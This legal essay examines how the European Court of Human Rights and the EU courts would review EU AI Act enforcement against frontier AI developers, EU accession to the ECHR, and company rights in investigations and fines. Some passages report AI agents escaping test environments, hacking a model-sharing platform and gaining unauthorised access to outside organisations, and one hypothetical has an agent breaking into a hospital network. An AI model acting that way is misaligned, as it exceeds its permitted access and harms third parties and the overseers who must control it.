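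The developer could create an act of the state by refusing to pay. Under Article 299 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a national authority would then check that the Commission's decision was authentic and allow its enforcement under national law. That was essentially the situation in *M. & Co.* But the authority would have no discretion over whether the developer owed the money, and the EU courts would already have reviewed the fine, so the presumption would probably apply. The developer would risk having its assets seized to get only a very limited review. It would get a full review only of what the state had decided itself, for example if officials searched premises without following national law.

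It could also rely on *Matthews* and argue that the member states were responsible for giving the Commission such powers. This argument would require a serious defect in the EU's system of protection, rather than a mistake in one case. In *Gasparini v Italy and Belgium* (2009), the ECtHR considered a similar argument about NATO's internal procedure for staff disputes and found no manifest deficiency. The EU courts offer considerably more protection than that procedure, including unlimited jurisdiction over AI Act fines.

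People harmed by a frontier model may find it easier than the developer to bring a case. If a model helped someone poison a family, the survivors could argue that the state had failed to protect life. The state would reply that only the Commission could have ordered the developer to make the model safer. That would be only a partial defence, because the state still controls its police, its criminal law and much of its law on damages, and the ECtHR could review how it used them. But the court could not decide whether the Commission should have acted sooner, so survivors whose only real complaint was about the Commission's supervision of the model would face the same gap in review as the developer.

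These limits make the two courts less likely to conflict over Article 55. They also mean that the companies with the most demanding duties under the Act have no outside court to correct the EU's mistakes about their rights.

### Whether the ECtHR should keep the presumption

The best reason for the presumption is that a state bound by an EU regulation cannot change it alone and can face financial penalties for refusing to apply it. If the ECtHR fully reviewed every act a regulation required, it could regularly leave states to choose between breaching EU law and breaching the ECHR. It would also be indirectly reviewing EU legislation that the EU could not defend as a respondent.

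The presumption depends on the quality of the EU's protection, much like the German Federal Constitutional Court's promise in *Solange II*, so it also gives the EU a reason to maintain its standards. The condition in *Michaud* gives national courts a reason to consult the CJEU before the ECtHR becomes involved, and the one in *M.S.S.* makes it harder for governments to present their own choices as EU obligations.

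Six of the judges in *Bosphorus* accepted the result but objected to much of the reasoning. They pointed out that a preliminary reference is not an appeal and cannot replace an individual's right to complain to an outside court. They also worried that states in an organisation such as the EU could face a lighter review than other states. Another judge, Georg Ress, thought the ECtHR had looked too much at the EU's procedures and too little at how strongly the CJEU protected each right. He wanted the ECtHR to assess equivalence separately for each right.

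Imamović develops the objection that the presumption of equivalent protection creates a double standard. The ECHR sets a minimum, yet an applicant from an EU state may have to show that protection fell manifestly below it, while an applicant from Turkey has to show only that it fell below. Many EU states also have a poor record on matters such as prison conditions, so trusting them more than other members of the Council of Europe is hard to justify. Imamović wants the ECtHR to abandon the presumption once the EU accedes to the ECHR. Pergantis thinks the problems with mutual trust can be remedied only by EU accession or by a finding that mutual trust regimes do not offer equivalent protection.

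Ress's proposal would suit AI particularly well. The CJEU has detailed case law on personal data, so the ECtHR has good reason to trust it there. Neither court has much experience with AI that affects a fair trial or freedom of thought, so a general finding from 2005 is weak evidence of how well the EU will protect those rights. The ECtHR could keep the presumption for data protection and examine newer problems more closely until the CJEU has ruled on them. *Michaud* already allows some of this closer review, because the presumption fails if a national court refuses to refer a serious new question to the CJEU. *Michaud* does not help where the CJEU has answered the question but its answer protects the right too weakly.

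Abandoning the presumption would mainly help people who challenge national decisions that EU law dictates. A frontier developer fined by the Commission would gain almost nothing unless the EU itself also became answerable to the ECtHR.

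## What EU accession to the ECHR would change

If the EU joined the ECHR, people and companies could complain to the ECtHR about the EU itself, including decisions of the European Commission. The EU has had a legal duty to join since December 2009, when the Lisbon Treaty added a provision to the EU's founding treaties that the Union "shall accede". The provision sets no deadline, and the EU has still not joined.

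### The duty to join and Opinion 2/13

The Commission first proposed accession in 1979, after the German Federal Constitutional Court had insisted in *Solange I* on reviewing Community law. France and the United Kingdom opposed the idea, according to *Legal aspects of the accession of the European Union* (Corlăţean, 2025), a report for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly. In 1996, the CJEU held that the Community could not join without a change to its treaties. The Lisbon Treaty made that change, and a 2010 amendment to the ECHR allowed the EU to become a party although it is not a state.

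A protocol to the EU treaties sets conditions on the duty to accede. Any accession agreement must preserve the specific characteristics of the EU and its law, and leave the powers of the EU's institutions unchanged. Negotiators completed a draft in 2013, and the Commission asked the CJEU whether it was compatible with the treaties. In *Opinion 2/13* (2014), the CJEU found that it was not. After such an opinion, the EU cannot conclude the agreement unless the negotiators amend it or the member states change the treaties.

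Most of the CJEU's objections rested on the autonomy of EU law:

- The ECHR lets states protect rights more strongly than it requires. The CJEU feared that member states would use this freedom to get around *Melloni*, which limits higher national standards where EU law applies.
- Despite the EU principle of mutual trust, the ECHR would require member states to check whether the others respect fundamental rights. The CJEU thought this would upset the balance on which the EU rests.
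- National supreme courts could use Protocol 16 to ask the ECtHR for an advisory opinion when they should be making a preliminary reference to the CJEU.
- The EU treaties forbid member states to take disputes about EU law to another court, but the draft left them free to bring such disputes to the ECtHR.
- The draft allowed the EU and a member state to answer a complaint together. To check whether a case met the conditions, the ECtHR would have had to interpret how EU law divides powers between them.
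- The draft gave the CJEU a chance to rule on EU law before the ECtHR did. But it did not let the EU decide whether the CJEU had already dealt with the question, and it covered the validity of EU law but not its interpretation, as Peers (2014) explained.
- The ECtHR could have reviewed acts of EU foreign and security policy that the CJEU itself has no power to review.

Corlăţean calls the opinion critical "to the point of hostility" and notes that the CJEU's own advocate general had considered the draft compatible, subject to some clarifications. The Council of Europe's legal adviser warned that if negotiators met every objection, the ECtHR might have less power over EU acts than it already had.

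The protocol gives the CJEU a reasonable defence of its procedural objections, and negotiators later met most of those. Its objections about mutual trust and foreign policy are harder to defend, because asylum transfers and overseas missions can expose people to serious harm and the CJEU was asking for less outside review of them than any state gets.

### The 2023 draft agreement

Talks resumed in 2020, and in March 2023 negotiators for the EU and the 46 Council of Europe states provisionally agreed on a revised text. The revisions address every objection except the one about foreign and security policy, which the EU promised to resolve internally.

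After accession, states could jointly apply a common level of protection, as long as it did not fall below the ECHR's. National courts could not ask the ECtHR for an advisory opinion on questions within the scope of EU law. Mutual trust would continue to apply, but states would still have to protect ECHR rights. According to the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *EU accession to the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025), the ECtHR would have to verify that states do not apply mutual trust automatically and mechanically. The ECtHR already requires something close to this.

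The *co-respondent mechanism* allows the EU and a member state to answer the same complaint. Suppose someone complains about a state that has applied an EU regulation it cannot change. A judgment against the state alone might not solve the problem. The EU may join the case if the complaint calls into question whether EU law is compatible with the ECHR, notably where the state could have avoided the violation only by disregarding EU law. The EU then becomes a full party, and the judgment binds it.

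Member states may also join a case against the EU as co-respondents, notably where the EU could have avoided the alleged violation only by disregarding its founding treaties, which only the member states can amend. If the ECtHR finds a violation, it holds the EU and the states involved jointly responsible, and they divide any compensation among themselves.

*Prior involvement* applies when the EU has joined a case as co-respondent but the CJEU has not yet assessed whether the EU rule is compatible with the right at issue. This would usually happen because no national court had made a preliminary reference. The ECtHR must then give the CJEU time to rule. *EU Accession to the ECHR* (2026) says this would take six to eight months under the CJEU's accelerated procedure. The parties can then comment on the CJEU's ruling, which does not bind the ECtHR.

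The draft also stops member states from bringing cases against each other at the ECtHR about the interpretation or application of EU law, and stops the EU and its member states from bringing cases against one another. If one member state brought a case against another anyway, the EU could ask for time to assess whether the dispute concerned EU law. *EU Accession to the ECHR* expects the ECtHR not to examine any part of the case that does, but *Between lights and shadows* points out that the draft does not expressly require it to declare the case inadmissible. States outside the EU could still bring cases, so the United Kingdom could bring one over the EU's treatment of a British AI developer.

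### The EU as gatekeeper

The EU would decide whether a case meets the conditions for adding a co-respondent. It would send the ECtHR a reasoned assessment, which the draft's explanatory report describes as "determinative and authoritative". The ECtHR would formally admit the co-respondent but could not question the assessment. The EU would decide in the same way whether the CJEU needs to rule first. *EU Accession to the ECHR* reports that the legal scholar Tobias Lock therefore calls the EU a "gatekeeper".

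The ECtHR could invite the EU to join a case but could not force it to. If the EU refused, the state would answer alone, as it does now, and the applicant would lose the chance of a judgment against the institution that made the rule. Under the draft, the refusal would not affect whether the case was admissible.

This arrangement is justified because, if the ECtHR decided who should answer, it would have to interpret the division of powers within the EU, which the CJEU objected to in 2014. However, the EU has a strong interest in the outcome, and its internal rules for making these assessments are unfinished. *EU Accession to the ECHR* reports that the Commission, the member states and the Council of the European Union find it difficult to agree on who should decide what, and that the Council's discussions are not public. If the Commission gets this task, it might have to decide whether the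 EU should answer for the Commission's own reading of the AI Act.

### Opinion 1/25 and foreign policy

On 21 November 2025, the Commission asked the CJEU whether the revised draft is compatible with the EU treaties. The CJEU has scheduled a hearing in this case, Opinion 1/25, for 7 and 8 December 2026.

*Between lights and shadows* raises doubts about whether the Commission's request is admissible, because the published draft still lacks a solution for foreign and security policy. In its 1996 opinion, the CJEU declined to rule on whether accession was compatible with the treaties because it had too little information about the planned arrangements. The article nevertheless calls a refusal unlikely this time, since the text is almost complete. It also notes that the Commission asked only about the agreement, although the negotiators addressed prior involvement mostly in the explanatory report.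 The CJEU may want it addressed in the agreement itself.

The CJEU has meanwhile narrowed the foreign policy problem through its own case law. In *KS and KD* (2024), relatives of people who had died or disappeared in Kosovo in 1999 sought damages because an EU mission had allegedly failed to investigate properly. The CJEU held that the EU courts can review foreign policy acts unless these relate directly to political or strategic choices. The courts can review how a mission chooses its staff or handles complaints, but not the resources or mandate that the EU gives it. The CJEU also held that a breach of fundamental rights is not enough by itself to give it jurisdiction.

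The ECtHR could therefore still review some choices that the CJEU cannot. *Why the Court of Justice Should Say No Again to EU Accession* (Butler, 2026) argues that the CJEU should reject the revised draft for the same reason as in 2014, because the treaty rules on foreign policy have not changed. Corlăţean reads *KS and KD* more optimistically, as a sign that the CJEU no longer sees its limited jurisdiction as an obstacle. Butler's view fits the wording of Opinion 2/13 better, since the CJEU objected there to any EU act being reviewable only by an outside court. The CJEU could still accept the draft if it considers the remaining gap small enough. *Of Snowballs and Yoyos* argues that the CJEU may also have to take a narrow view of autonomy to accept some of the draft's other solutions.

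The foreign policy dispute has little to do with AI. The frontier duties belong to internal-market law, and the EU courts can fully review how the Commission enforces them. But the EU cannot join the ECHR for internal-market law alone, so whether an AI developer can ever bring a case against the EU at the ECtHR may depend on how the dispute over overseas missions is resolved.

The Commission expected an opinion 18 to 24 months after its request, between May and November 2027. If the opinion is positive, the governments in the Council must agree unanimously, the European Parliament must consent and every member state must approve (Council of the European Union, *Accession of the European Union to the European Convention*, 2025). All 46 parties to the ECHR must also ratify the agreement. The 2010 amendment that opened the ECHR to the EU also needed every party to ratify it, which took six years.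 Accession before 2030 therefore seems unlikely.

### Pressure from governments

Some of the governments whose approval the EU needs have become more critical of the ECtHR. In May 2025, the leaders of Austria, Belgium, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland published a letter arguing that the court had interpreted the ECHR too broadly on migration. They wanted more freedom to deport people. The Council of Europe's secretary general, Alain Berset, welcomed a discussion but warned against interfering with the court's independence.

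Diritti Comparati's *Pressure to reform the Convention system* (2025) warned that these states could hold up accession until others met their demands. They are a third of the EU's members, and under the unanimity rule any one of them could do so alone. The article also predicted that the EU would rather wait for reform before signing. So far, the dispute has not stopped the process. The Commission made its request to the CJEU six months after the letter.

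In December 2025, ministers from the Council of Europe's member states called for a political declaration on migration and the ECHR, to be ready for its May 2026 ministerial session in Chișinău. Such a declaration cannot amend the ECHR or the draft accession agreement. The national approvals are a greater risk to accession, because a parliament that wants to limit the ECtHR's influence has little reason to give it power over the EU as well.

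### Complaints about the Commission under the AI Act

Suppose the EU has joined, and the Commission fines a frontier developer €300 million for inadequate testing in proceedings the developer thinks were unfair. Applicants must use the EU's own remedies before they go to the ECtHR, so the developer would first have to challenge the fine at the General Court and then appeal to the Court of Justice. After that, it could bring a complaint against the EU at the ECtHR. In *Connolly*, the ECtHR refused to hear a complaint because only EU institutions had acted, but it could no longer refuse one for that reason.

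The EU would normally be the only respondent. Member states could join the case if the problem lay in the EU treaties, but they would not normally need to join over the AI Act, because the EU's institutions can amend it themselves. The prior involvement procedure would not apply either, because the EU would be the main respondent and its courts would already have ruled.

If the developer won, the ECtHR could award compensation but could not annul the fine or decide what Article 55 means. The EU would have to correct the violation, perhaps by repaying the fine, and the Committee of Ministers would supervise this. The EU and its member states would have 28 of the Committee's 47 votes, so the draft includes special voting rules to stop them from blocking supervision.

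The case would take about 31 months in the EU courts and about three years at the ECtHR, so the developer would wait more than five years for a judgment about a model it had probably long since replaced.

People harmed by a model would have a harder time. Suppose a frontier model helped someone poison a family, and the survivors believe the Commission knew of the danger and should have restricted the model. They would struggle to force the Commission to act, because the EU courts rarely hear such claims from people to whom the decision would not have been addressed. They could sue the EU for damages, but would have to prove a sufficiently serious breach of a rule that protects individuals. If they lost, they could complain to the ECtHR that the EU had failed to protect life or had given them no effective remedy.

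The draft accession agreement does not require the EU to act outside its powers. But lack of power would be a weak defence here, because the AI Act gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the frontier duties. Accession could therefore close the gap in review that survivors now face when they complain only about the Commission's supervision.

The gatekeeper problem would arise when a national court applies the Act. Suppose a rejected job applicant loses her claim for an explanation because the CJEU has read Article 86 narrowly, and she then brings a complaint against the state to the ECtHR. If the EU joined the case and the ECtHR found a violation, the EU would share responsibility and could amend the Act. If the EU stayed out, the judgment would bind only the state, which could not amend the Act and would breach EU law by departing from the CJEU's reading.

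### The presumption after accession

The draft leaves it to the ECtHR whether to keep the presumption of equivalent protection. Imamović argues that accession would remove both reasons for the presumption. States would no longer face conflicting obligations, because the EU would also be a party to the ECHR, and the EU could defend its own law. She adds that if the EU kept the presumption because it protects rights well enough, several states with strong courts could demand the same privilege.

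Some scholars suggest giving the EU a wide margin of appreciation instead, for example in economic law or disputes between private parties. Imamović accepts that the EU should have a margin where other parties to the Convention would get one, but wants the ECtHR to apply the same criteria to all of them.

Her argument is strongest when the EU is a party to the case. When the EU declines to join, as in the job applicant's example, the state still faces the conflict that led the ECtHR to create the presumption. The court could drop the presumption whenever the EU takes part and keep a limited version for states that have to answer alone. But the EU could then get a lighter review of its rules by staying out of the case. Full review in every case would remove that incentive but leave some states with judgments they could not carry out by themselves.

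### Disagreements that would remain

Accession would help most where the courts disagree about a right in the ECHR. Suppose the CJEU held that a chatbot's inference about a user's illness does not interfere with her private life, and the ECtHR held in a case against the EU that it does. The EU would then have to comply with the ECtHR's judgment. Today, only Article 52(3) of the EU Charter ties the CJEU to the ECtHR's reading. The CJEU would still decide whether the inference is a serious incident under the AI Act.

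Accession would also make conflicting duties easier to reconcile. If EU law required developers to delete chatbot conversations and the ECtHR required states to make developers keep them, the EU could join the case and would then have to help remove the conflict, for example by amending its data protection law. Until the conflict was removed, developers would still have to choose which duty to follow.

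The CJEU and the ECtHR would still differ after accession where the CJEU demands more than the ECHR does or applies Charter rights that the ECHR lacks. Accession also would not settle disputes between the CJEU and national constitutional courts, which is partly why the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights considers complete agreement unlikely. The ban on advisory opinions would prevent a national supreme court from getting incompatible answers from the two courts about the same AI system. But the ECtHR would then usually hear about a problem with the AI Act only after the CJEU had ruled and companies had adapted.

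## Company rights when regulators investigate and fine AI developers

Until the EU joins the ECHR, a developer under investigation by the European Commission must rely on the EU courts to protect its procedural rights. The CJEU and the ECtHR have disagreed about several of these rights, mostly in cases about cartels and searches. In two cases from 1989, the CJEU had to interpret the ECHR before the ECtHR had ruled on the point, and the ECtHR later interpreted the ECHR more generously. The AI Act gives the Commission powers similar to those it uses against cartels, so frontier developers will probably rely on the same case law.

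### The first information requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, counts more than 30 recipients but dates the requests to 1 September. Mätzler's date is probably more accurate, because his firm represents model providers in the EU.

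In September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). It emerged in October that an OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and that an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026).

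The Commission has since asked the two companies how many incidents there were, where the EU was affected and how they have changed their safety practices, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). By late November the Commission had not announced a fine, and an open letter from civil society groups and researchers urged it to use further measures if necessary, including model evaluations, fines and removal from the market. The question about changed practices is legally delicate because explaining what a company has improved also reveals what was missing before.

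### The right not to incriminate oneself

In *Orkem* (1989), the Commission suspected a French chemical company of taking part in a plastics cartel and ordered it to answer questions. The company claimed a right not to give evidence against itself. The CJEU found no such right in the text of the ECHR or in the ECtHR's judgments, but held that the Commission cannot force a company to admit an infringement, because the Commission must prove the infringement. The company had to hand over documents and answer factual questions, such as who had attended a meeting, but could refuse to answer questions that would make it admit fixing prices.

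The ECtHR recognised a right to silence four years later, in *Funke v France* (1993). French customs officers had found foreign bank papers at Jean-Gustave Funke's home and ordered him to produce statements for his accounts. He refused, and a court fined him. The ECtHR found a violation because the authorities had tried to make him supply evidence of offences he had allegedly committed.

*Saunders v United Kingdom* (1996) concerned Ernest Saunders, the former chief executive of the brewer Guinness. He had to answer government inspectors' questions about a takeover, and prosecutors later read his answers to a jury. The ECtHR held that the right against self-incrimination covers neutral statements about facts as well as confessions, since prosecutors can use both. It does not cover material that exists independently of the suspect's will, such as a blood sample or documents seized under a warrant.

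The two courts therefore differed on compelled factual answers, which *Orkem* allows and *Saunders* restricts. The CJEU removed much of this difference for individuals in *DB v Consob* (2021). Italy's financial regulator had fined a man €300,000 for insider dealing and €50,000 for refusing to answer its questions. The CJEU held that an individual can stay silent, even about facts, if the answers could establish liability for an offence with punitive penalties. It drew on the ECtHR's case law to reach this conclusion. It distinguished its competition judgments on companies and left them in place.

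The European Court of Human Rights has not clearly decided whether companies have the right against self-incrimination that it upheld in Saunders v United Kingdom. It has explained the right partly as protection against improper pressure on the accused, which fits a person better than a company. But it has also said that prosecutors should prove their case without forcing evidence out of the accused, and that reason applies to companies too.

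Article 91 of the AI Act states that providers "shall supply" the information requested and mentions no right to silence (European Commission's *Article 91*). Article 101 allows fines for ignoring a request or giving misleading answers (ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*). If the CJEU applied *Orkem*, the AI Office could ask which tests a developer ran and what they showed, but could not require the developer to confirm that its safeguards were inadequate.

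It is less clear whether the August requests, titled "Simple request for information", were compulsory. In competition law, a company can decline to answer a simple request, and the CJEU held in *Dalmine* (2007) that a company that answers one cannot claim that it was compelled. The Digital Omnibus adopted this distinction between voluntary and compulsory requests for AI systems that a developer builds on its own model (EUR-Lex), but Article 91 does not make it for models. A developer that answered in August might therefore need to show that Article 91 required it to answer.

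Model evaluations raise fewer self-incrimination problems. Weights and source code already exist when the Commission asks for them, so they resemble the documents and blood samples in *Saunders*. A model's outputs during a test are better understood as measurements of an existing product than as statements by the company. But an engineer who has to explain those outputs could rely on the right to silence in *DB v Consob*, particularly if national prosecutors might charge her personally.

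### Inspections and remote access

In *Hoechst* (1989), a German chemical company refused to let Commission inspectors search its offices without a warrant from a German court. The CJEU held that the right to respect for the home in Article 8 of the ECHR did not cover business premises, but that EU law separately protected companies against arbitrary or disproportionate searches.

The ECtHR took a different view in *Niemietz v Germany* (1992), holding that Article 8 can cover professional premises. The authorities had searched a lawyer's office to identify the author of an insulting letter to a judge. In *Société Colas Est v France* (2002), the court extended this protection to companies. It found a violation because French competition inspectors had searched road builders' offices and seized thousands of documents without prior authorisation from a judge.

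The CJEU changed its position six months later in *Roquette Frères* (2002). It said that courts must take account of *Niemietz* and *Colas Est*, and that a national judge must make sure a search is neither arbitrary nor excessive before authorising force to help Commission inspectors. The judge may ask the Commission for explanations, but cannot demand its file or decide whether the investigation is necessary. Only the EU courts can review the Commission's decision.

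The ECtHR does not always require a warrant. In *Delta Pekárny v Czech Republic* (2014), competition officials had inspected a bakery company without a judge's approval. The ECtHR found a violation because no court had effectively reviewed the inspection afterwards, including whether it was necessary and how far it went. In *Deutsche Bahn* (2015), the CJEU upheld the Commission's system of inspections without prior judicial approval, relying on the fact that courts could review them later. It also showed that such review can work by annulling two of the three inspection decisions, because the Commission had told its inspectors in advance about a suspicion that the first decision did not cover.

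The courts now broadly agree on searches, and the Digital Omnibus largely copied the *Roquette Frères* test into the AI Act. The AI Office can enter business premises, copy records, seal rooms and question staff. If national law requires a judge's authorisation, the judge makes the limited check that the CJEU described. These powers concern AI systems, such as a chatbot that a developer builds on its own model. The articles on the models themselves provide for information requests and evaluations but do not mention searches of premises.

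Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or if the information it requested is insufficient. No judge has to approve access to the model first. CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for technology companies, objected that the draft rules gave the Commission "unlimited" access to models and said access should be a last resort. The Commission's final rules require access to be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives, without ranking the methods.

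Neither court has decided whether remote access to a model amounts to a search. The closest ECtHR judgment is probably *Bernh Larsen Holding v Norway* (2013), where tax auditors demanded a copy of all the data on a server that several companies shared. The ECtHR treated the demand as an interference with their rights under Article 8. It found no violation, partly because the tax office kept the copy sealed while it dealt with the companies' complaint. The AI Act's rules provide no such pause, so a developer that wants one would have to ask the General Court to suspend the Commission's decision.

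Later review also depends on evidence of what the evaluators did. CCIA Europe argued that the Commission's power to have a developer switch off logs of its access conflicts with the developer's cybersecurity duty under Article 55. Using that power would also make it much harder for a developer to prove, as Deutsche Bahn did, that officials had looked for something outside their mandate. The CJEU could solve this by requiring the Commission to keep its own record and give it to the court.

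### Fines from several authorities

Both courts restrict second punishments for the same conduct. In *Zolotukhin v Russia* (2009), prosecutors charged a man over disorderly behaviour at a police station after he had already spent three days in detention for it. The ECtHR held that two offences are the same if they arise from substantially the same facts, even if they are classified differently in law.

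The ECtHR softened this rule in *A and B v Norway* (2016), which concerned taxpayers who had received both tax penalties and criminal convictions. A state may run two sets of proceedings if they are sufficiently connected in substance and time. The proceedings should serve complementary purposes, avoid collecting the same evidence twice where possible, and lead to a proportionate total penalty. In *Jóhannesson v Iceland* (2017), the ECtHR found a violation because the tax and criminal proceedings took more than nine years in total but overlapped for only about a year.

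The CJEU reached a similar position through different reasoning. In *Menci* (2018), Italy had imposed a tax penalty on a businessman for unpaid VAT and then prosecuted him. The CJEU treated this as double punishment that a state can justify if clear rules allow it, the authorities coordinate, and the total is not excessive. It extended this approach in *bpost* (2022), where a postal regulator had fined Belgium's postal company €2.3 million over its discounts and the competition authority had later fined it €37.4 million. The CJEU had previously allowed a second fine in competition cases if the two laws protected different interests, but in *bpost* it applied the test of identical facts, as in other areas of law.

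Suppose a security flaw lets strangers read users' medical conversations with a chatbot. The Irish data protection authority might fine the developer under the GDPR, and the Commission might fine it under Article 101 of the AI Act for poor cybersecurity. If the chatbot belongs to a very large online platform, the Commission could also apply the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on platforms. The maximum fines are 4%, 3% and 6% of worldwide turnover respectively, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could in theory owe €2.6 billion. The developer would argue that all three fines were based on the same facts.

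The authorities' best reply would be that each fine punishes a different aspect of the failure and that they had worked together. The AI Act does not make such cooperation easy, because for AI systems the Digital Omnibus lets the AI Office use information it collects in an investigation only for the purposes of the Act. Another authority might therefore have to gather the same evidence again.

The Commission has five years to fine a model provider, but each request for information restarts that period, up to a general limit of ten years. It has proposed similar limits for AI systems (Rijo, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, 2026). An AI Act fine that followed a GDPR fine by eight years would be hard to present as part of one coordinated response.

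A developer invoking the right not to be tried or punished twice for the same offence would usually be better off at the CJEU than at the ECtHR. The ECtHR's rule comes from Protocol 7 to the ECHR, which Germany and the Netherlands have not ratified and which covers only repeated proceedings within one state. The EU Charter's rule also applies across borders. In *Volkswagen Group Italia* (2023), the CJEU applied it to an Italian fine of €5 million and a German one of €1 billion for the same manipulation of diesel emissions. The court has not yet decided how the rule applies to a GDPR fine followed by an AI Act fine.

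### Court review of fines

The ECtHR treats large regulatory fines as criminal penalties when applying the right to a fair trial, even if national law calls them administrative. In *Menarini Diagnostics v Italy* (2011), the Italian competition authority had fined a pharmaceutical company €6 million over the price of diabetes tests. The company complained that an authority rather than a court had punished it. The ECtHR accepted the system because a court with full jurisdiction could review and change the decision on both fact and law. It found that the Italian courts had done more than check whether the authority had acted lawfully.

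Ten weeks later, in *KME* (2011), copper tube producers argued that the General Court had deferred too much to the Commission. The CJEU rejected the appeals, but held that EU courts must review the facts and the law in depth and cannot use the Commission's discretion as a reason not to. In *Schindler* (2013), a lift cartel case, the CJEU cited *Menarini* and found the EU's system compatible with that judgment. The two courts' stated standards are now nearly identical.

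The CJEU can review all Commission decisions under the AI Act, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* confirms, but its unlimited jurisdiction covers only penalties. If the Commission orders a developer to withdraw a model, which could cost the developer far more than a fine, the court can annul the order but cannot replace it with a milder one.

The quality of the review will depend on how closely judges are willing to examine technical disagreements. Suppose the Commission says that a developer should have run 10,000 adversarial tests and the developer says that 2,000 were enough. A court that asked only whether the Commission had made an obvious mistake would probably not meet the standard in *Menarini* and *KME*. To meet it, the court might have to appoint its own expert.

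Full review can also make up for some weaknesses in the Commission's procedure. The draft rules gave a developer as little as 14 days to respond to preliminary findings, and CCIA Europe asked for at least four weeks. The final rules allow at least 21 days and limit the response to 50 pages. Only outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can see the unredacted file, so the developer's own engineers may be unable to check evidence from other companies. A court that examined the evidence afresh could correct errors caused by these limits.

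Mistakes are harder to correct if the Commission keeps a model off the market before opening proceedings. CCIA Europe argued that the AI Act gives the Commission no such power over models and that the draft did not guarantee a hearing. The objection about hearings is only partly right, because a recital reproduced by Springlex gives model providers the procedural rights in the EU's general law on product supervision. Those rights include a hearing before a measure is taken, or soon afterwards if the matter is too urgent to wait.

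The size of a fine can itself violate the ECHR. In *Google LLC and Others v Russia* (2025), Russian courts had fined Google for refusing to remove political videos from YouTube. They had also ordered it to restore the account of a television channel whose owner was under American and EU sanctions, with a daily penalty that doubled every week. The ECtHR found that both the removal requests and the order to restore the account violated Google's freedom of expression. It also found that the Russian courts had violated the right to a fair trial by not properly justifying their decisions. Strasbourg Observers' *Poll* (2026) notes that this was the first judgment to address a major content-sharing platform's own rights and responsibilities under the ECHR's article on free expression.

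The AI Act's penalties are much easier to defend than those in *Google* because they have a ceiling and a court can reduce them. Even the daily penalties for AI systems, at up to 5% of average daily turnover, would be about €2.7 million a day for a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion, and they cannot double. *Google* would help a developer most if a national authority used fines to make the developer change what its chatbot says about politics. A fine for poor cybersecurity would not raise a comparable free expression issue.

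A company also has to show that it can challenge the decision. In 2021, the Irish data protection authority fined WhatsApp €225 million after the European Data Protection Board, an EU body, issued a binding decision in the case. The General Court dismissed WhatsApp's challenge to the Board's decision as inadmissible, because only the Irish decision was final. But in February 2026, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *WhatsApp Ireland v European Data Protection Board* (C-97/23 P) that WhatsApp could challenge the Board's decision, because the decision had binding effects and left the Irish authority no discretion on the points it settled.

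A frontier developer could use this judgment if the Board settled a dispute about the developer's training data. The judgment also supports a challenge to a compulsory request for model access under the AI Act, even while the investigation is still under way. It would not help against preliminary findings or an alert from the scientific panel, since neither binds the developer.

### An incident report as evidence for a fine

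Suppose an agent built on a frontier model breaks into a hospital's network and shuts down its appointment system for two days. The developer must report the incident under Article 55. In its report, the developer describes the sequence of events and adds that the model had broken out of its permitted environment in 3 of 200 tests before release, that managers had postponed a fix, and that the safeguards were inadequate. A year later, the Commission quotes the report in a decision fining the developer €200 million for failing to mitigate a systemic risk.

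The Commission's reporting template states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. That prevents the Commission from treating the mere filing of a report as a confession, but it does not stop it from using the contents. The likely results under each court's case law are as follows:

| Evidence | CJEU, if it applies *Orkem* | ECtHR, if *Saunders* protects companies |
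|---|---|---|
| Existing logs and test records | Usable | Usable |
| Facts stated in the report | Usable | Probably not usable |
| Statement that safeguards were inadequate | Not usable if the duty to report compelled it | Not usable |

The Commission would argue that the developer was not compelled to make the last statement. Article 55 requires "relevant information" about the incident and possible corrective measures, and the developer could have described the failure without judging its own safeguards. Developers that sign the code of practice commit to reporting more, including an analysis of the causes and of any safeguards that failed, but signing is voluntary. The developer would reply that a report without this analysis could lead to a fine for incomplete reporting.

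*O'Halloran and Francis v United Kingdom* (2007) would give the Commission's approach some support at the ECtHR. Two car owners had to tell the police who was driving when a speed camera photographed their cars. The ECtHR found no violation, because people who keep cars accept certain duties under driving rules and the police had asked for only limited information. Developers also choose to enter a regulated market, but an incident report reveals far more than a driver's name.

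In *De Legé v Netherlands* (2022), the ECtHR allowed Dutch tax authorities to use a man's foreign bank records, which they had obtained by threatening penalties. The court distinguished these records, which already existed and which the authorities knew about, from documents that someone creates under compulsion for criminal proceedings. That distinction could decide the case. An incident report exists only because the law requires it, but its first purpose is to prevent further harm. The ECtHR would have to decide whether the report's later use as evidence matters more than that purpose.

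The courts probably differ in strictness. The Commission could satisfy both by using the report to find out what happened and then proving the breach from logs and test records that existed before the incident. This would usually be possible against a developer that keeps good records, but harder if the report contained the only account of why managers postponed the fix.

If the CJEU allows free use of the reports, developers will have a reason to let lawyers write them and to leave out doubts about their own safeguards. EU aviation law addresses this problem by generally barring states from opening proceedings over unintentional breaches they learn about only through mandatory safety reports, although national criminal law still applies. The AI Act has no such rule.

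The CJEU could settle the question for EU law if a developer challenged the first fine based on an incident report. It would have to decide whether the reasoning in *DB v Consob* extends to companies and, if not, whether *Orkem* protects a developer's account of its own failures. The ECtHR could not hear the developer's complaint about that fine, because *Connolly* requires that a state be involved in some way.

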